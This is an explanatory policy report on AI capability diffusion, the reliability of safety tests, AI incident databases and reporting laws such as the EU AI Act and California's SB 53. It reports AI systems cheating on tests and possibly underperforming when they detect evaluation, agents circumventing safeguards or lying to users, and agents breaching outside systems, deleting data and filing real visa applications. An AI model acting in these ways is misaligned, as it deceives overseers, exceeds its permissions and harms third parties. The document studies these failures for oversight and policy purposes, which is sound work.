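Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time society has to prepare before a capability becomes widely accessible. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argued that governments should use this time to strengthen their defences, because they are unlikely to permanently prevent a capability from spreading. AISI similarly calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time".

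Defenders can rarely use the whole diffusion lag. The organizations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but a hospital is no safer until its software supplier writes a fix and the hospital installs it. Suppose the lag is five months, finding a flaw takes one month and writing the fix takes two. The hospital then has two months to install the fix, and less if it did not get early access.

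Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser to produce working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them in an update. Software companies may therefore have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, as well as find flaws sooner.

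Access also widens in steps. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*, and need several expensive chips to run. A criminal group could rent those chips, but a teenager with a gaming computer would have to wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier models within a year. A country might therefore have about five months to protect itself against organized criminals and up to a year before almost anyone could use the same capability.

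Training costs fall too. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If the price of computing stayed the same, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost between $1.7 million and $33 million a year from now. More organizations could then build such a model, and some would do so without safeguards.

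A government can only measure how long open models take to match an advance after they have matched it, so it has to plan using earlier lags. In July, AISI warned that its estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the large recent advances in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It would be safer to plan for four months than for seven.

### AI that speeds up AI research

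These lags would be a poor guide if AI began doing most AI research, because new capabilities might then appear much faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* regards how much AI is speeding up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. It suggests revising plans that assume slow progress if AI either completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. It also recommends tracking scores on private benchmarks and asking researchers how much AI helps them.

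Another of its suggested indicators is the time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, usually measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, a rate that would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 AISI had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would multiply the time horizon by almost 6 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

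The 50 percent trigger would be hard to apply without an agreed way to measure automation. Writing code is only part of research, and a person who approves a change after one small correction may count as contributing as much as someone who designed it.

A government institute could test research ability more directly by asking a model to invent a training method and comparing the result with one that people recently developed. The comparison would mean little if the human-developed method were already in the model's training data, so the institute would need a new human-developed method for each generation of models.

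*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* favors a standard way for companies to measure automation, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be far less reliable. But it predicts that individual companies will hesitate, because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators.

A government also needs to know what people let AI agents do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes actions such as transferring assets. AISI has also studied about 177,000 tools that connect agents to other systems. If a growing share of these tools could make payments, for instance, the possible damage from a faulty or hijacked agent would increase before any incident occurred. Business surveys that ask only whether a firm uses AI would miss this change. But some published tools may have hardly any users,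 so an agency would also need to know how often agents use them.

### How far can officials trust the tests?

High scores may not lead to real harm. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off security alerts and a route its designers built in, so a model that completes it might still fail against a well-run bank. Sceptics also point out that no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, which had done about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But companies release such models with safeguards, and a capability can exist for months before anyone uses it to cause harm. The tests compare models better than they predict damage. A failure is also more informative than a success, because a model that can't get through an undefended network is unlikely to get through a defended one, provided the testers made a serious effort to get its best performance.

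AISI says it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not optimize its setup for them. A determined attacker might put more effort into optimizing theirs.

Tests also become too easy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which hid much of the difference between the models. The difference was clear on a newer benchmark, ExploitBench, where CAISI measured scores of 57 percent for Mythos Preview and 41 percent for GPT-5.5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that scores on leading benchmarks often approach the maximum within two years of the benchmark's release, and suggests tests that add new questions every month. An institute would have to keep paying for new tests, much as a statistical agency pays for its surveys every month.

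When a score becomes a target, developers may improve the score more than the model. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. A model can also inflate its own score by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model did this in tests by Irregular. Private questions make it harder to train for a test, and testers can check the record of what a model did before accepting its answer. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak.

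Developers may prefer their models to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities when a high score could delay a release or bring in regulators. A model that detects a test could also do worse than it would in real use, with or without its developer's encouragement. Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work and check whether a model does suspiciously badly on one kind of task. They can also download an open-weight model and test it on their own computers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, so the developer can't serve them a different version. But none of these measures can prove that a test has captured a model's full ability, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

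Tests that start at release miss models that companies are keeping secret. If a company has a capability for three months before it releases the model, a five-month lag between public releases is really an eight-month lag. Defenders can't use the extra three months if they don't know about the model. Governments would need early access, by agreement or by law, to gain that time.

Capabilities can also jump ahead of the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Extending the earlier trend would have put a model like it around November 2026, not April. Frequent testing can detect a jump like this soon after it happens, though it can't predict one. An institute that tested models only once a year could miss the whole period between a capability's first appearance and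 its release as a free download.

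## What do AI incident databases show, and what do they miss?

Tests measure what a model can do, usually before many people have used it. Governments and researchers mostly rely on public databases of AI incidents for evidence of what goes wrong afterwards.

### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in reports, mostly news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 84 percent of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors come across an article and pass it on, rather than searching for cases. Human editors then decide whether it describes an incident and file all reports of the same event under one number. They accept near misses, which the OECD would class as hazards.

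Deciding what counts as one incident can be difficult. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The harm had no clear start or end, and an editor could reasonably record it as a single incident or as a separate incident for each family.

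The OECD's monitor uses software to decide what counts as an incident. Its news service groups articles about the same event and finds about 1,000 such groups involving AI every day. A small language model discards the groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD says in one place that this yields about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it yields about 30. By mid-September 2026 the monitor held about 17,000 entries, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

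Part of that difference comes from duplicates. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, so a lawsuit filed months after a death may become a separate incident. It can also record many cases as one. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry for a study of nearly 700 cases in which chatbots and agents ignored instructions or deceived users.

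These quirks can greatly affect totals. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three cases remained.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), a smaller project, indexes similar public reports by its own methods. Its name suggests a wider scope than the other two.

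Totals also depend on what editors have been working on. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers 101 new entries in the AI Incident Database from August to October 2025. Atherton's roundups from February, May and August 2026 cover 108, 109 and 148, bringing the database's numbering to 1,618. Atherton warns against reading the rise to 148 as a jump in harm. Fake videos around Kosovo's election had prompted a search through older local coverage, and at least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo.

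### Can language models classify incidents?

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label each incident by severity, cause, type of risk and risk level under the EU's AI Act. *Time* magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report have used the results to describe trends.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of these labels. Two people with backgrounds in AI research labelled ten incidents separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The researchers compared eight language models' labels with the final ones, using a score called kappa for the severity and risk-level ratings. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

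The two people often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. Several models matched or beat the human score on severity, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk level. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human score on all five sets of labels.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds. The researchers refined the instructions using the same ten incidents on which they then tested them, so the model may do worse on new ones. They also compared each model with labels that two people had discussed and corrected, but compared the people with each other's first attempts, which favored the models. A kappa of 0.31 is also a low standard for judging whether incidents are becoming more severe.

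The labels are probably good enough to help a researcher find relevant cases. Small changes over time are harder to trust, especially if MIT changes the model. When the researchers repeated a question, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94 percent of the time, but the cheaper Haiku 4.5 only 69 percent. MIT plans to relabel the whole database with its new method, which should prevent an artificial jump between old and new entries.

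The OECD also uses language models to decide whether an article describes an incident at all, and the pilot did not test this step. A mistake here changes the total number of incidents, not just the label on an entry.

### What makes a count rise?

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity

Exposure is the amount of use, the harm rate is the number of harmful events per use, and reporting propensity is the share of those events that reach the database. Suppose a database has 20 incidents involving a chatbot one year and 40 the next. Here are three possible explanations:

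| | First year | More use | More reporting | More danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million | 20 million | 10 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Actual harms | 200 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The count doubles in all three cases. In two of them the risk per conversation has halved, and in one of those the number of people harmed hasn't changed. The right response would also differ. A government might need to stop sales of a chatbot that had become twice as dangerous, whereas a safer chatbot with four times as many users might call for more crisis counselors.

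Something similar happened with autonomous vehicles in the United States. Companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency, so the share of those crashes that they report should be fairly stable. Mengesha and colleagues found that reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But they estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The mileage is uncertain because they extrapolated it from industry figures, but only a large error would reverse the result.

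Changes in news coverage can also distort incident trends. The OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This decline doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the share also falls when newspapers print more articles about other AI topics, such as companies' profits.

### A test against California's crash reports

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how much the AI Incident Database can reveal when nobody corrects it with better data. Sean McGregor, who founded the database, is one of the authors. They borrowed the idea of phases from epidemic control, where officials often have to act before they have precise figures. Their six phases for a type of AI harm are:

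1. **No evidenced occurrence.** Nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has noticed one.
2. **Rare occurrence.** Isolated cases appear.
3. **Rapid expansion, unmitigated.** Incidents grow faster than use of the technology.
4. **Endemic, unmitigated.** Incidents settle at a high rate, and safeguards have not brought it down.
5. **Endemic, mitigated.** Incidents still happen regularly, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm.
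6. **Rare, mitigated.** Safeguards keep incidents infrequent and mild.

Each phase suggests a different response. Officials might just monitor a rare harm, but send investigators if it starts to expand. To assign phases, Abraham and colleagues used nowcasting to correct for late reports and, where they could, adjusted for exposure and media attention. They then applied fixed rules to the level and trend of the resulting series.

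Autonomous vehicles were a good test because California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days and to report annual mileage. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the database, which held 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. They give the overlap as 85 months, but their stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

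The two records had little in common. The correlation between their monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. Allowing the database a delay of two months raised the correlation only to 0.199, still too weak to rule out chance. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the two records achieved:

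κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

News reports of these incidents appeared 170 days after the event on average. A few very late reports account for much of that average, since the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days. But anyone using the database to look for a recent change would have to wait months for complete data.

Risk estimates based on the database can even rise while collisions fall. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the California reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the risk that Abraham and colleagues calculated from the database rose slightly because the suspension attracted so much coverage.

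The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database also includes incidents from outside California and crashes of Teslas under a driver's supervision. It never recorded more than four incidents in a month, and even an unbiased sample that small would follow the monthly totals only loosely. The test gives good reason not to use these monthly counts to track crash risk, but it reveals less about how biased the database is, because small numbers and different coverage would have weakened the match anyway.

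### Would experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of experts assign the phases, using both the database and their knowledge of an industry. For example, an expert on driverless cars would know when a company had launched a service in a new city, and would expect more incidents there even if the cars were no more dangerous.

Instead of convening such a panel, they read the incident reports themselves and picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, an incident in June 2022 that marked Cruise's arrival, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. They report that this approach identified two of the most important shifts in the state's collision data.

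This is weak evidence for the remedy, because Abraham and colleagues knew what had happened to Cruise when they chose the dates. They also assumed that companies would not make their cars more dangerous, which left mileage as the main explanation for any change. That may be reasonable for robotaxis, but a warning system has to detect when a product is getting worse. A better test would be to give the database to experts who had not seen the collision reports, ask them to assign phases, and score their answers against California's data.

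### The deepfake case

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Public demand for judgments about them is strong. Atherton's February 2026 roundup described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Abraham and colleagues cite this as a reason to make such judgments more carefully.

They applied their method to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. No authority counts how many deepfakes people make, so they estimated exposure from the popularity of eight free deepfake programs on the code-sharing website GitHub. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed higher on average for the remaining 43 months. They classified deepfakes as endemic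 and unmitigated.

When Abraham and colleagues changed the settings, they still found a quiet period followed by a more dangerous one, but the details changed. Dividing the data more finely puts the main jump in January 2023 and shows risk falling back close to its long-run average from February 2025. The paper links the March 2022 jump to Roop and FaceFusion, two face-swapping programs that came out only in 2023. The original six-phase rules would classify the later period as endemic but mitigated, but Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk structurally.

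Their comparison of who could respond is more persuasive. Uber stopped testing its autonomous cars almost immediately after one killed a pedestrian in 2018, and regulators knew which company to contact. By the time governments took an interest in deepfake programs, people had copied them thousands of times, so nobody could recall them. Open-weight models with dangerous capabilities would pose the same problem.

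### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods and ask whether exposure and harm per use went up or down, rather than trying to place a harm in one of six phases. They first make the question precise by specifying the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For example, "Are self-driving cars getting safer?" might become "How many crashes with injury or property damage do autonomous vehicles have per million miles on US public roads each year?"

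The analyst then estimates exposure and harm with the best evidence available:

1. Take the figure from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. If there isn't one, combine several partial sources.
3. If those are inadequate, ask experts for a plausible range.
4. If the experts can't agree, or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom, don't give an estimate.

Incident databases mainly provide a minimum, because the true number of harms can't be lower than the number of genuine cases on record. The less certain of the two estimates determines how much confidence to place in the answer, which falls into one of four categories:

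| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is flat or too uncertain, the harm is labeled "unclassifiable". A harm labeled "mitigating" can still hurt more people every year if use grows fast enough.

Comparing two periods removes some of the bias in a database. If E is exposure, h the harm rate and p the reporting propensity, the ratio between the counts in two years is:

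E₂h₂p₂ / E₁h₁p₁

If the chance that an incident gets recorded, p, is the same in both years, it cancels out of the ratio of the two years' counts, even if it is tiny. But p often changes when a harm becomes news, as it does with drug side effects.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In the paper's main example, Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how many of the conversations Americans have with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm include a response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

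The AI Incident Database was little help in estimating the number of harms. It had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but a language model's estimate of the harms in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that described a widespread problem rather than a particular case.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore built an estimate from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot. They then used OpenAI's tests of its models to estimate that about 60 percent of ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

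| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, but the chance that a conversation was harmful fell by almost half, so the result was "mitigating". After accounting for uncertainty in the estimates, the method assigned a weight of 58.6 percent to "mitigating", 31.6 percent to "unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent to "escalating".

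The answer depends heavily on OpenAI's tests. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the total number of such conversations by the share of bad responses in those tests. When they then divided the harmful conversations by the total, any error in the total would largely cancel out, leaving OpenAI's own measure of how much its models had improved. The tests also used especially challenging conversations, so the 60 percent figure is probably too high for ordinary ones. The trend could be quite different on companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

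Even so, the estimate is more useful than the database count, because readers can see which assumption matters most and ask other companies for the same figures.

Deliberate attacks were much harder to assess. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms were causing more data breaches. In one set of industry reports, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300, but the size of most victims was unknown. The number of failed attacks was also unknown. Mengesha and colleagues labeled the trend "unclassifiable", and did the same for deepfake investment scams. Trends in the misuse of dangerous capabilities will often be hard to classify too, since attackers don't report their attempts.

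### What can the databases warn about?

The databases are most useful for recognizing a new kind of harm. Atherton's May 2026 roundup describes a cluster of reported failures by AI agents that could act on real systems. An agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's live database, another deleted a user's entire drive while trying to clear a cache, and a third deleted 15 years of family photos. A few reports like these are enough for a company to reconsider which files its agents can delete, even if it doesn't know how often such failures happen.

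Most entries are lagging indicators. Hazards might give earlier notice, and they made up 5,312 of the 14,530 entries that Mengesha and colleagues counted in the OECD's monitor. But the category includes more than near misses. The monitor classed one article as a hazard because it discussed how people might misuse AI for espionage and cyberattacks, although nothing had happened. A run of opinion columns about possible misuse could therefore raise the count.

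Many harms never reach the databases. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that AI was involved, keep a record and tell a reporter or another outsider. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If only half the remaining cases got through each of these six steps, fewer than 2 percent would reach the database.

Sudden, dramatic incidents with an English-speaking victim who is willing to talk are the most likely to be recorded. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes people in certain districts of a non-English-speaking country might never appear. Atherton has searched Balkan news sites and fact-checking services to reduce this bias, and the number of older cases found there suggests how much the database had missed. Mandatory reports could fill some gaps, but only if the law covers the incident and officials share what they receive.

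### Collecting reports from social media

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looks for AI misbehavior in what users post online instead of relying on news coverage. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems posted on the social network X. They looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers don't share, and for related behavior such as ignoring a direct instruction. They scored each report out of nine, kept those with at least five points and removed duplicates, which left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. None was catastrophic, but in some, agents got around safeguards or lied to users.

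Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. Incidents relative to posts rose almost threefold, so if posts are a fair measure of public interest, more reporting explains only part of the increase. But neither figure accounts for how many people were using AI agents. That number probably grew quickly too, so the rate of harm relative to use may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

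The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, counted more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June. The OECD's monitor logged them all as one entry.

Social media can reveal incidents much faster than the news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that signals could arrive within minutes, and no AI company has to cooperate. Links to shared conversations are also good evidence because users can't alter them, though they can fake screenshots. However, people who post about AI on X are not typical users, and they can only post what they notice, so they would miss the actions of an agent that hides them well enough.

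## Which AI incidents must be reported, and do the rules catch the important ones?

Incident databases depend on someone noticing a harm and telling a reporter. Reporting laws should reveal more, because they require companies that run AI systems to tell a government about incidents even if no journalist has heard of them. The European Union and California already have such laws, and those in New York and Illinois will apply from January 2027. But in 2026 AI agents repeatedly broke into other organizations' systems or misused government websites, and none of the known cases clearly triggered a duty to report under the US state laws.

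### Who must report what

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that an agent has escaped from a test, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. The main duties come from the EU and three states:

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
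| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | National authorities | 15 days, but 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
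| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |

California and Illinois also give companies only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Under the EU AI Act, the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to developers of models such as GPT or Gemini, while the one in Article 73 applies to companies that sell finished products for sensitive uses. The Act's rules for high-risk systems start later than those for general-purpose models. Article 55 sets no fixed reporting deadline, but a voluntary EU code of practice suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

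The state laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 calculations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

New York's deadline is shorter than California's, and it can also start earlier. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a company in New York must report once it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California requires a report only when one has definitely occurred. A company that is still investigating might therefore have to report to New York but not to California.

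Lawyers disagree about when the duty to report incidents starts in Illinois. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that most of the act takes effect in January 2027, and that only the requirements for safety frameworks and audits start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in 2028.

### What counts as serious

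A short deadline is of little use if few incidents qualify. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law reserves this term for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.
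- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Only the last kind can occur before anyone is hurt. If criminals stole a model's weights in January and used them to injure someone in June, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident until June. The company might not know by then that its model was involved. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition.

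The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In most cases, the harm must still have happened already.

Most of these triggers are lagging indicators. They make sense for keeping an official record of disasters, but California's legislators also wanted reports to warn officials when dangerous capabilities emerge. A report required only after an injury will often come too late for that.

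### The White House demand and the October guidance

The US federal government began asking for much more in October 2026. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, stated on October 9 that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the task force called this "not optional" but did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. The task force's statement also did not define an incident, so a company could not be sure whether a brief, harmless escape inside its own network would count.

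According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force soon assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance with more precise terms, together with two security agencies, the NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency).

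NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits that its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take those actions. An agent making an unauthorized payment on its own initiative is probably a control incident, but an agent following instructions that a criminal hid on a web page is not in itself one.

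A control near miss is an event that created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, an agent might try to leave its test environment through a gap that an engineer had closed an hour earlier.

Unlike California's definition, this one doesn't require any harm. It also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company. The press release from NSA (2026) makes this less clear by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance itself clearly includes incidents that occur during development and never affect an outside system.

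The guidance contains ten practices, including limiting what agents can access, keeping evidence and checking containment before restarting an agent. The last three are coordinating with those affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies recommend that companies score the severity of incidents, but they left a common scale for future work. Without one, a company can follow the guidance and still decide for itself what is serious enough to report.

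### Five cases from 2026

The reporting delays in the year's best-known cases varied from days to months:

| Incident | Event and detection | Notice | Clear legal duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face | Both in July | OpenAI disclosed it in July and also informed the EU's AI Office | Not in California; uncertain in the EU |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI knew by about late August | Australia's government, about a month after OpenAI found out | None |
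| Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems | During a test by an outside laboratory | The public, nearly two months later | None |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 US visa applications | One in May and 19 in August; detected in late September | State Department, October 8 | None |
| An Anthropic model sent police a false homicide tip | July; detected in late September | Philadelphia police, early October | None |

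OpenAI told Australia's government about the Medicare breach in an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. Fischer and Presta recount that Google told the public about Gemini's intrusions only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Anthropic's cases involved a different delay, which came before the company noticed the problem. Once it knew about the visa applications, it took at most a couple of weeks to notify the State Department, which is close to California's 15-day limit but well over New York's 72 hours. But the first application had gone unnoticed for about four months. All the state deadlines start when the company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, so a shorter deadline would have saved a few days at most, while better monitoring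 could have saved months. International health rules have the same weakness.

None of these incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone. The State Department did not process any of the visa applications, and most of the reported attacks by agents did not expose personal data. The state laws arguably worked as intended by not requiring reports of them. But a government would want to know about the Hugging Face breach before somebody got hurt, because it showed that a leading developer's containment had failed and that its agents could attack a company they had no instructions to target.

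California officials concluded that the breach did not meet their reporting threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers this gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

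California could still investigate by other means. Its attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then issued a subpoena, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A subpoena can produce more detail than an incident report, but the attorney general has to know about an incident before asking for documents.

It is also uncertain whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach. The attack didn't clearly cause any of the harms in the AI Act's definition. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. OpenAI reported the breach anyway, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

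The federal definition of a control incident would probably cover all five cases. Hoefer makes this point about the visa forms case, in which Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy and the model went to the real website when the copy failed to load. Nobody had hacked the model, and it had not broken into the State Department, so the usual computer security categories don't fit the case well.

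The Gemini case also raises the question of who should report an incident when a company lets someone else test its model. The outside laboratory may notice the incident first, but the developer understands the model better. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users still needs work.

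### Incidents outside the largest companies

All five cases involved companies large enough for the state laws to cover. These rules could be harder to apply to an attack with an open-weight model. The model's developer may have used less computing power than the threshold, and can't monitor downloaded copies. California encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models but doesn't require it.

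Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this a serious gap. They cite University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. They also point to the hundreds of thousands of agent tools that people had published and downloaded by early 2026. They think such incidents urgently need independent reporting.

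California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. But their reports must meet the same demanding definition, and an ordinary user is unlikely to know how much computing power the developer used to train a model. A hospital that finds an unfamiliar AI agent in its network may not even know which company developed the model.

### Testing the rules on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for the reasons that reporting rules miss incidents. They developed their own rules for deciding which incidents need an international response, tried them on ten real incidents, and compared them with laws in force in April 2026. Their rules ask eight questions:

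1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as some do for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident have the same root cause as earlier ones?
5. Has it caused a recognized kind of harm, and was that harm severe?
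6. Do countries need to work together to contain it?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

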